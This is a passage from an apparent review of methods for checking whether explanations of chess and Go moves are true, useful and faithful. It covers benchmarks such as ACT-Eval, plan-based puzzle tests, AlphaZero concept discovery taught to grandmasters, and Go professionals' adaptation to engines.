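5. Retrain only the connecting layers of each copy on other questions, and repeat the test.

| Answers as play improves | After retraining the connecting layers | Likely explanation |
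|---|---|---|
| Get worse | Recover | The network still has the knowledge but represents it differently |
| Get worse | Stay worse | The knowledge is gone, or is no longer in a form these layers can read |
| Stay the same | Improve | The network learned something new that had not reached its answers |
| Improve | Change little | New knowledge reaches the answers without further language training |

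A network's answers can fall behind its play even if their accuracy stays constant. For example, it might improve from 60% to 90% at playing ladders correctly but still answer only 60% of questions about them correctly. The network has forgotten nothing, but in a system meant to explain knowledge that people lack, this gap matters as much as forgetting.

Further runs could add replay or a reward for correct answers, to see how much of either is enough. Leaving one kind of question out of all the language training would also test the commenter's prediction about new kinds of questions. McGrath and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they probed AlphaZero at successive checkpoints. But they trained new probes for each checkpoint, as in the fifth step, so their results don't show whether a connection made early in training would still have worked later.

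## Checking whether an explanation is true, useful and faithful

When players or language models rate an explanation, one score can cover three properties. An explanation is true if its statements about the board and the coming moves are correct. It is useful if people play better after reading it. It is faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the move.

The checkmate that BT4 hesitated over shows why truth, usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. A commentator might write that White should take the pawn on h7 with the queen, because the bishop on d3 protects the queen there. The comment is true, and a student who reads it will find the mate. But it does not explain why BT4 hesitated, which had much to do with White's own pawn on g2. Explanations can also be useful but partly false, or true but unhelpful.

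### Checking claims one at a time

ACT-Eval, which *Hallucinations on the Board* introduced in August 2026, tests whether comments on chess moves are true. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the comment into claims about the position, and each claim into parts that a program can test. Every claim includes the moves that lead up to it, so that it makes sense alone.
2. GPT-5.4 then acts as a judge. It has to use chess tools, which can look up the piece on a square, list what that piece attacks, play out a sequence of moves or ask Stockfish for an evaluation. A claim counts as correct only if all its parts are.
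3. The judge compares the claims with points that strong players made about the same move, to see how many of them the comment covers.
4. The comment's verdict on the move is compared with Stockfish's. A move is good if it costs at most 10 percentage points of winning chances and bad if it costs more than 20. Moves in between don't count.

In the endgame where Stockfish moved Black's king from f4 to g3, White had a king on h1 and a rook on e6, and Black had a rook on d2. A language model might explain the move like this: "From g3 the king attacks White's rook, and Black can next check on d1. The check leads to checkmate, so this is a strong move."

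| Part of the comment | How a tool tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The king attacks White's rook | List the squares next to g3 | False, because the rook is on e6 |
| Black can next check on d1 | Play the king move, a White reply and the rook move | True |
| The check leads to checkmate | Ask Stockfish for the best line | True |
| The king move is strong | Compare it with Stockfish's best move | True |

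One of the four parts is false, so the error rate is 25%. The first two parts belong to the same claim, which therefore fails, leaving two of the three claims correct. Suppose an expert had explained that the king on g3 guards g2 and h2, so the white king cannot escape, and that a rook check along the first row then gives mate. The comment covers only the second of these two points, so its coverage is 50%. Its verdict is right, but it leaves out why the mate works.

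### Fewer errors, but not always more insight

The researchers tested six language models on 325 moves. Of these, 75 came from an instructional book and 50 from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates Tournament. The other 200 came from positions where Maia-2 predicted that players rated 2000 would make mistakes. Only the book and tournament moves had expert points. In the table, arrows lead from the result without chess tools to the result with them. The last column is the F1 score for recognising bad moves, from 0 to 100.

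| Model | Parts that were false | Expert points covered | Bad moves recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 60.9% | 22.2 → 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5 → 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2 → 93.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 30.1% → 57.2% | 23.3 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

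Tools made every model more accurate, but they did very little to help GPT-5.4 and Gemini cover the experts' points. A model can look up whether a square is under attack, but it still has to decide which facts matter. Even with tools, only 59.4% of GPT-5.4's claims were entirely correct, up from 53.9%. The judge rejects a claim if any part of it is false, and can also reject a claim whose parts are all true if one doesn't follow from the other as stated.

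The scores for bad moves need careful reading because 224 of the 265 moves that counted were good, so a model that never criticised a move would be right 84.5% of the time. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, close to the true number of 41, but only five of those 39 were bad. With tools, it found all 41 and wrongly called two good moves bad. The result with tools mostly shows that GPT-5.4 can repeat an engine's verdict, because the tools include Stockfish, which also supplied the correct answers.

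Most of the smaller open models' errors were misplaced pieces or illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided these basic mistakes, but without tools they lost track of the board several moves into a variation. With tools, false verdicts became rare, and most of the remaining errors were tactical, such as claiming a threat that doesn't work or overlooking a defence.

### What a language model's rating misses

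The researchers also scored 500 comments with both ACT-Eval and GCC-Eval, the automatic rating that Kim and colleagues developed. ACT-Eval marked at least half the parts as false in 264 of the comments. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of these a relevance of 4 or more out of 5, and 25.0% a completeness of 4 or more. One comment received 4.9 although two of its three main claims were wrong.

A false statement can be relevant to the move, so anyone who uses GCC-Eval's score as a general measure of quality will accept many false comments. The coherence scores in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* also come from a language model's ratings and warrant similar caution.

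A comment can also pass the truth check but leave out the key idea. In one position, Black gives check with the queen on h4. After the white king moves to g1, Black's rook captures a bishop on g2 with check, uncovering the black queen's attack on White's undefended queen. One comment explained this and covered both expert points. Another praised the attack on the exposed king and mentioned some real threats. Its claims were defensible and its verdict was right, but it never mentioned the rook capture and covered neither expert point. A student who read it might well play the check and then miss the winning rook capture.

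### How far to trust the judge

Four players with Lichess ratings between 1800 and 2200 reviewed 50 of the judge's decisions. They agreed 83% to 94% of the time when the judge marked a claim false, but only 14% to 57% of the time when it marked a claim true. This suggests that the judge misses many errors and that the published error rates are too low. But the sample contained only about 15 claims that the judge had marked true, and a player's answer of "mostly correct" counted as a disagreement with the judge.

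On 29 claims that all four players confidently rejected, the judge missed 21% of the errors with tools and 48% without. Its remaining mistakes came from how it used the tools, not from the tools themselves. For example, a comment claimed that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The judge found that the knight could still get there after several White replies, which supported the claim, but it called the claim false.

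The measured error rates depend on the judge. Switching the judge to Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the error rate for Gemini's own comments from 7.5% to 3.2% and raised the rate for GPT-5.4's comments from 9.5% to 12.8%. Both judges ranked the three models they scored in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

The coverage score depends on what one expert happened to write, so a comment that explains a different but equally good idea gets no credit for it. Padding carries no penalty as long as it is true. ACT-Eval also leaves out claims that no tool can test, such as that a piece is on its most active square or that White has the initiative. Players constantly use such terms to explain quiet moves, so the truth check covers the smallest share of claims about the engine moves that are hardest to understand.

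### Measuring whether a description improves play

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tests whether a description helps someone play. Stockfish builds a small tree of moves from a puzzle, with its best move at each of the solver's turns and the three strongest replies at each of the opponent's. A language model turns the tree into a short plan. A player then reads the plan and plays the puzzle.

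A plan that covers only the expected line would fail as soon as the opponent did something else. Cui and colleagues therefore test side lines too:

1. The player makes a move.
2. Stockfish lists the opponent's three best replies, and the player answers each of them.
3. Stockfish evaluates the three resulting positions, and play continues from the one that is worst for the player.
4. This repeats until the puzzle ends, and the final position determines the score.

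The score is the chance of winning that the Lichess formula gives for the final position. For a player who ends up 300 centipawns ahead, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × 300)), or about 0.75. An equal position scores 0.50.

Two language models, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, acted as players on 100 Lichess puzzles. The o3 model wrote all the descriptions in the table.

| Help for the player | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
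|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description written from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description written from the tree of moves | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The full tree of moves | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish plays instead | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The description gave o3 most of the benefit of the full tree. Concept names alone gave it none, although similar names had made GPT-4o's commentary much more accurate in Kim and colleagues' study. A word like "fork" may remind a commentator what to write about, but it doesn't identify the move to play. The weaker player benefited a lot from descriptions based on concept names, partly because o3 had added its own moves. When o3 also criticised and rewrote its descriptions, its score as a player rose to 0.851, the same as with the tree. When gpt-oss-120b revised its own descriptions, they got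 worse.

Thirty university students then played 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved ten without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. The best possible score was 0.722.

| Help for the students | Expected line only | Side lines included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Solution from the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |

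Both kinds of text helped students. When only the expected line counted, students scored higher on average with the model-written text, though the stronger students did not. When side lines also counted, the weak, average and stronger groups all scored higher with the book's solutions. But there were only 30 students and their scores were spread by about 0.13, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between the texts could be chance. When o3 took the same test, it scored higher with the model-written text even when side lines counted, so language models can't simply stand in for human readers.

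The book's solutions are short and explain the idea. In one puzzle, White's queen captures a piece on d5, and the book explains that if Black's queen recaptures, a knight check on c7 will fork the king and queen. o3's description recommends the same capture and lists answers to several of Black's replies, but it calls the piece on d5 a pawn when it is a knight. That claim would fail a truth check, but a student who followed the advice would still start with the right move.

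### What better play does not prove

A description can raise the score without giving the reader any understanding. With the model-written text and only the expected line to play, o3 reached the maximum of 0.722 in every run, but it could have done so by copying moves. Testing readers on new positions would show whether they had learned the idea.

The score also depends on the player. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where o3 scored 0.083 without help and 0.453 with the full tree, while the engine scored 0.651. Even with an exact list of good moves, o3 did not match the engine, so its lower score of 0.388 with a description may reflect o3's ability as much as the quality of the text.

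In the student version, the researchers stopped each line at the student's first mistake and scored the position at that point, so later mistakes couldn't lower the score. The test also tries only three replies at each turn, and a fourth might expose a gap in the plan. It has only been used on puzzles, where one move is usually clearly better than the others.

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy, so that a player can recover the intended moves. A description can meet this definition without giving the engine's reasons for those moves. Their language models were given Stockfish's moves but none of the computation behind them, so the descriptions and scores would have been identical if Stockfish had chosen the same moves for entirely different reasons.

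### Ideas that hold beyond the positions shown

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test whether the idea in an explanation also separates good from bad among positions the language model hasn't seen. This test falls between checking whether an explanation is true and checking whether it is useful. They chose 100 positions from master games where the best move keeps a modest advantage and another move loses it. Stockfish then played out several continuations of each.

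A language model is given four positions that follow the best move and four that follow the weaker one. It has to express the difference between the two groups as a short program that answers yes or no. Press and Golubev run the program on 24 other positions: eight that follow the best move, eight that follow the weaker one, and eight where the player chose the best move but later gave the advantage away. The score is the program's lowest accuracy across these three groups.

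Suppose the model's idea is that Black has a pawn on d6, and this is true of all eight good positions and false of all eight that follow the weaker move. If the pawn is still there in the eight positions where the advantage later disappeared, the third accuracy is zero and so is the score. The pawn's presence happened to differ between the two moves but wasn't the reason for the advantage.

Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly, and the best of eight models scored 17.3%. Press and Golubev then had each model propose ideas over 100 rounds and kept those more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Choosing from these ideas raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%. In Go, with KataGo supplying the evaluations, the same method raised Fable 5's score from 15.9% to 31.4%.

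These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, because chance rarely makes any of the three accuracies zero. Real ideas about the board often give the same answer for similar positions, so they tend to score zero on at least one group.

Some evidence suggests that the score measures useful chess knowledge. Sets of ideas with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's evaluation of which of two continuations was better. Fifteen titled players preferred the higher-scoring of two explanations in 60.8% of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error just reaches 50%.

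Plans of the kind that Cui and colleagues found useful scored only 2.4% on this test. A plan is for one position, while the test checks for features that last through many continuations, so the low score doesn't mean such plans are bad advice. But a reader who follows a plan successfully may learn nothing that applies later. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an idea reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

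### Recovering a move from its explanation

Parfenova tests language models that choose a chess move and explain it, reasoning that the real reasons for a move should point to it. A program masks the move and other direct hints in the explanation, and a second model then tries to work out the move from what remains.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations for 200 endgame puzzles. When it also guessed the moves from the masked explanations, it recovered its own move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the explanations' style, but the puzzle's correct move only 6% to 9% of the time. The explanations may convey the model's choice, even when it is wrong, or the model may have picked the same move again after looking at the position. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had not chosen the moves, recovered only 6% to 10% of them.

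Parfenova gave these two models several kinds of input on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often they named GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| Input | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations helped so little that the improvement could be due to chance. In more than half of these cases, the models failed to name a readable move, so the low figures partly reflect a formatting problem.

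A second experiment avoids that problem by measuring the probability a model gives each legal move. A move usually consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. If the first of two tokens has a probability of 0.5 and the second has a probability of 0.4 given the first, the move has a probability of 0.2. Parfenova ranked all the legal moves by the probabilities Qwen2.5-32B gave them, with and without GPT-4.1-mini's explanations.

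Masked explanations didn't reliably change the correct move's ranking. Unmasked ones raised the share of puzzles in which GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first from about 10% to between 40% and 60%, but didn't improve the correct move's ranking. A plausible explanation of the wrong position can evidently mislead a model. With explanations from other puzzles, the share of puzzles with the correct move among the top three fell from 42% to 26% for short explanations and from 40% to 22% for step-by-step calculations.

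Familiar chess terms can also mislead. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move could be recovered from 54.8% of the explanations that used an expected term, such as "promotion" or "opposition", and from 25.9% of those that didn't. The move was correct for 14.0% of the explanations with such a term and 11.1% of those without. In rook endings, the move was correct slightly less often when the explanation used such terms.

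Parfenova describes the test as a behavioural substitute for faithfulness. An invented reason can pass it by pointing clearly to one move, and a model's real reason can fail because it may apply to several. The results are still evidence against these explanations, since most contained too little information to single out the move. But GPT-4.1-mini is a weak player whose moves were legal only about half the time, so stronger models might do better. The study also tests only language models' own moves, so it doesn't show whether an explanation of a move by an engine like Leela gives the engine's reasons.

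### Removing a reason to see whether the move changes

A stronger test is to interfere with the reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that think in writing before they move. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, a game less common in training data than chess. GPT-5 converted 9,696 pieces of the models' written reasoning into trees of the moves they considered.

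The researchers then compared two accounts of how the models choose a move. Suppose the written reasoning considers moves A and B. The position right after A looks good, with a value of 0.6, but a reply found later in the reasoning lowers it to −0.5. The position after B is worth 0.2 and stays near that value. A player who uses the whole tree would choose B, while one who looks only one move ahead would choose A.

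The one-move account predicted the choices better for every model tested. It alone was right in 1,236 cases, and the whole-tree account alone was right in 512. When Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning and had the models choose again, the choice also depended mainly on the paragraphs about immediate moves. Earlier work had found that people's moves in this game fit the whole-tree account better.

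These models often wrote out variations several moves long that had little effect on their choice of move. The variations might be correct, but a reader would naturally mistake them for the reasons behind the move. Deleting paragraphs is not a perfect test either, because the gaps may disrupt a model in other ways.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model that gave false reasoning and then chose an optimal move. On a three-by-three board with one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two O's and one empty square. The board it described can't have been what led it to that move.

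Experimenters can test an explanation by editing the engine's activations, since it has no written reasoning to cut. To test whether Leela chose a knight move because it traps the queen, they would weaken the features for the trapped queen and see whether the move becomes less likely. As a control, they would also need to weaken unrelated features by the same amount, since any large disturbance might change the move. Lin and colleagues did something similar with the pawn on g2, but they started from the network's features rather than an explanation in words. For a system like QUEEN, which often prefers a different move from Leela's, experimenters would also have to decide whether they are testing the system's reasons or Leela's.

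### Which check suits which question

| Question for the engine | Suitable check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is true of the board? | Split the answer into claims and test each with a program | Terms without an exact definition, such as "initiative" |
| What happens after a move? | Play out the line and the opponent's other good replies | Replies that nobody tried, and positions the engine misjudges |
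| Why did the network choose this move? | Remove the stated reason from the activations and see whether the choice changes | Reasons that are spread over many features |
| Is there an idea that people lack? | Test the idea on new positions, then test people who have learned it | Whether the engine itself uses the idea |

Checking whether an explanation is true and useful requires an engine that evaluates positions more accurately than the explanation's source. ACT-Eval and the score that Cui and colleagues use both treat Stockfish's evaluations as correct. This works well for comments by language models, which play far worse than Stockfish, but less well when the explanation comes from the strongest engine available, because the check then compares that engine's evaluation with its own or a weaker program's.

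Rules and endgame tables can still settle many claims, and a longer search can correct an engine's initial evaluation. But suppose an engine recommends a quiet move and explains that a weak pawn will decide the game 30 moves later. If every strong engine overestimates that weakness, the explanation passes the truth check, and players who follow it get higher scores. An explanation that correctly described the pawn as harmless would fail the check. Only a stronger engine or a proof could reveal the mistake.

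Researchers can test faithfulness even if the engine is wrong about the weak pawn, because faithfulness depends on whether the pawn influenced the engine's choice. They can test for that influence by editing the engine's activations.

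## Finding ideas new to people and teaching them to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined, so they can't reveal an idea that no player has had. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* is probably the most complete attempt to find such ideas in an engine and teach them to people. Schut and colleagues extracted concept vectors from AlphaZero and kept those that another network could learn and that seemed to be missing from human games. They then had four of the world's best chess players study positions that illustrate the concepts, without describing the concepts to them.

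Schut and colleagues' model for an idea new to people is the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, which AlphaGo played in 2016. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose that move. Players still discuss it, but people can't learn much from one surprising move. Schut and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find the ideas behind many such moves.

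### Directions that human games do not reach

They first checked whether AlphaZero was likely to have ideas new to people. They ran its network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and put the activations in two tables, one for each set of games, with one row per position. They then computed each table's rank, the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0) have rank 2, because the third is twice the first plus three times the second. Adding the row (0, 0, 1) would raise the rank to 3.

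| Part of the network | Rank for grandmasters' games | Rank for AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher than those from human games, although the ranks of the raw board descriptions were almost equal. The researchers used 17,184 positions, more than any layer has activations, so that the sample size would not limit the rank. They concluded that layers 19 and 23 were the best places to look for new concepts. Lomasov and colleagues also found that familiar concepts were harder to read in the late layers of a different chess network.

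This is only indirect evidence of superhuman knowledge. A direction adds to the rank even if the positions hardly differ along it, and most directions are not ideas that anyone could use. The totals also don't show how far the two sets of directions overlap. In layer 19 the totals add up to 16,126, less than the 16,384 available, so the two sets could in principle have nothing in common. A direction may also be missing from human games because grandmasters avoid certain positions, even if they understand them.

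### From a search tree to a concept vector

To find complex ideas, Schut and colleagues looked for positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle late in its training. They picked positions from its games where its network's top move differed from that of a version 75 Elo points weaker. In each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines from the same search tree. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between those might be arbitrary.

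If the search preferred a line because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present along the better line than along the worse one. The method looks for the simplest vector v that fits this pattern:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, respectively. Minimising the sum makes the vector sparse, as with the AlphaZero probes. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

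Take a network with only three activations and a line of two moves. Suppose the first activation is 2 higher in the better line after both moves. The second is 1 lower after the first move and 1 higher after the second, and the third does the opposite. If v has to score the better line at least 1 higher at each step, the cheapest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which ignores the two activations that don't consistently favour the better line. (The published formula requires no minimum difference. Read literally, it has the useless solution v = 0, so the actual computation must have ruled that out somehow.)

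When a layer has 16,384 activations, a huge number of vectors can fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore added worse lines that branch off later, after one or more moves of the preferred line. For ideas about what a line avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. If an idea matters only to one side, they applied the conditions to every second position.

The method worked well on familiar concepts with labelled positions and needed little data, but nobody has labels for unknown concepts. A vector that meets the conditions distinguishes better lines from worse ones, but the search may have chosen the better line for some other reason that happened to coincide with the concept the vector represents.

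### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To test whether a vector was useful, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line also scored higher along v at every step. They call these positions prototypes of the concept. They then taught the concept to a student network:

1. Choose the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that picks the same best move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It can play chess but presumably doesn't know the concept.
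2. Train it on some of the prototypes to reproduce the finished network's move probabilities.
3. Count how often the two networks agree on the best move in prototypes that the student hasn't seen.
4. Train another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games and compare the results.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes for a selected concept, students agreed with the finished network as often as a checkpoint did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. They learned the concepts faster than students trained on random positions, but they also improved more than those students on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good chess lessons in general, and the test doesn't establish that each set teaches one distinct idea.

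This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next filter measured novelty by trying to rebuild each vector from the k main directions in grandmasters' games, and then from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the novelty would be 0.05. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the test with the student, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the test for novelty.

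A vector can pass with a very small difference, even if the human directions account for most of the vector. The researchers also accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because any complex idea relates to general ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness. They count a familiar idea as potentially new if AlphaZero applies it in an unfamiliar kind of position or combination.

### The study with four grandmasters

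The original preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), names the four players. They were Vladimir Kramnik, who had also worked on the earlier study of AlphaZero's concepts; Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz chess. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. The study had three phases:

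1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, 12 or 16 in all, and wrote down their thoughts. The preprint gives two hours for this phase.
2. The player spent an hour on the same positions, now with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random and never told the players which ones belonged together. They say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this appears to include the repeats in the second phase, which would leave 24 to 32 different positions. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

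| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The players are numbered to keep their results anonymous. (The published table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the change it reports fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the preprint.) Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three, and did worse on two.

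The grandmasters' comments were mostly admiring. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One wrote that a position was "very complicated" and that it was hard to know what to do. Even after seeing a solution, one player said the idea was hard to spot.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5. Black then attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This is the position the grandmaster's move would have produced, except that Black has had a free move to put the pawn on h6.

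The pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves the f6 knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen by the bishop on g7. White ignores the attack and takes the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures on d4.

White has given up a queen, traditionally worth 9 points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the black king is then exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7. Players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack. Here White calmly keeps developing pieces after the sacrifice, which is much less common.

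The second published puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later, in AlphaZero's line, White sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, even though this opens the position around the white king on b1. The grandmaster missed the idea in this puzzle too, but went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description could fit many good moves, and they admit that it may not be immediately clear what the two positions have in common or why AlphaZero would treat them as examples of a distinct concept.

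### How much the players learned

The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had only four players. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and did not change on three. However the gain is divided among those concepts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. Chance would still not usually produce a gain that large, but one player accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers.

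The study also had no control group. Players may do better on a second set of puzzles because they are used to the format, or because they have learned that the answer is often a strange quiet move. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but consider it less likely in elite players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. Comparing these players with others who had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question. The researchers ran that comparison with their student networks, and the results suggest it matters, because training on prototypes also improved the networks' play elsewhere.

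Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero may also have marked some moves wrong that were nearly as good as the official solutions. The concepts came from positions where a slightly weaker version's network preferred a different move. The stronger version's 75-point Elo lead gives it an expected score of about 61%, so the weaker version was still far better than any person. A score based on how much each move lowered the chance of winning would have given partial credit for these near misses.

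*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, questions whether the players lacked the concepts in the first place. Its example is the bishop move. A grandmaster may well consider provoking the pawn but fail to see that White can later sacrifice the queen, which the whole idea depends on. In that case AlphaZero's advantage is in calculation. This explanation doesn't easily account for the improvement in the last phase, because an hour of studying solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate better. It could account for many of the puzzles that the players still missed. One could test the explanation by showing players the position after the queen sacrifice and asking who is better. A player who knows that White is better there, but rejected the bishop move, probably failed to calculate the line.

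### Why the players got positions and not words

Schut and colleagues left out descriptions for practical and theoretical reasons. Their method produces a list of numbers, and any program that turned the numbers into sentences could introduce errors. A failure to learn might then be due to a bad description. Chess players also routinely learn from sets of puzzles on a theme, and the best players are very good at seeing what the examples have in common.

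The theoretical reason is that words already have meanings, so describing a new idea in ordinary chess terms will make it sound like the old ideas those terms refer to. The researchers suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new word. They found it difficult to label even their own examples without oversimplifying them. In one, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen so that it can regroup on the other side of the board. Their label for this is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

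The argument is a good reason not to expect a short definition, but it doesn't rule out verbal teaching. A teacher can explain "ko" to a new Go player with a few examples and words the player already knows. A sentence directing attention to the pawn on h6 might have helped the players even if it captured only part of the concept, but no player received one, so the study didn't test this. The study is evidence that people can learn ideas from an engine without language, but it doesn't show whether language would have made the learning faster or slower.

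### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go professionals have been learning from superhuman engines on a much larger scale, also mostly without verbal explanations. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they calculated

gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

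where V is the chance of winning according to Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine. If the engine's move leads to a 56% chance and the player's to 53%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average was about 3.5.

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave professionals a stronger player to imitate, but they could see only its moves. After Leela Zero came out in October 2017, they could also see the chance of winning in any position and the engine's reply to any move they wanted to try. The gap between their play and the engine's hardly changed in the 19 months before Leela Zero's release, then fell clearly. Professionals improved mostly in their first 50 moves of a game, with no visible change from move 51 to move 140. Those who had no access to the engines because they were doing military service did not improve.

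Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the engine's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But "reasoning" here means variations and winning chances, the kind of output engines have always produced. The difference may also have arisen because players could use Leela Zero to analyse their own mistakes, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that came up in them. Conscripts may also have had less time to practise.

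The professionals trained with Leela Zero, which was also used to evaluate their moves, so the gap partly measures how closely they had come to agree with it. The gap can shrink without any gain in understanding. When a 13-year-old professional secretly used an AI program in an online tournament game, her average gap was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. Memorising opening moves would also shrink the gap, and the professionals' improvement was in the opening.

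*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) extends the analysis to 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Decisions again became clearly better after superhuman engines appeared. Players also more often chose moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. This suggests that professionals were exploring, not only repeating each other. But a move new to the records of human games could still have been copied from an engine.

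Studies using other measures suggest that engines have had a more modest influence. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted the distribution of opening moves only slightly and briefly. However, the analysis concentrates on the first two moves of each game, which leave little room for new ideas. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in games from the last 300 years, players' agreement with engines had been growing long before engines existed and then rose steeply from 2017.

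Beheim also describes how players can adopt a verdict without the reasons for it. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move that had a respectable record and was growing in popularity. The move soon disappeared from professional games. An engine could have the same effect by displaying a low winning percentage for a move.

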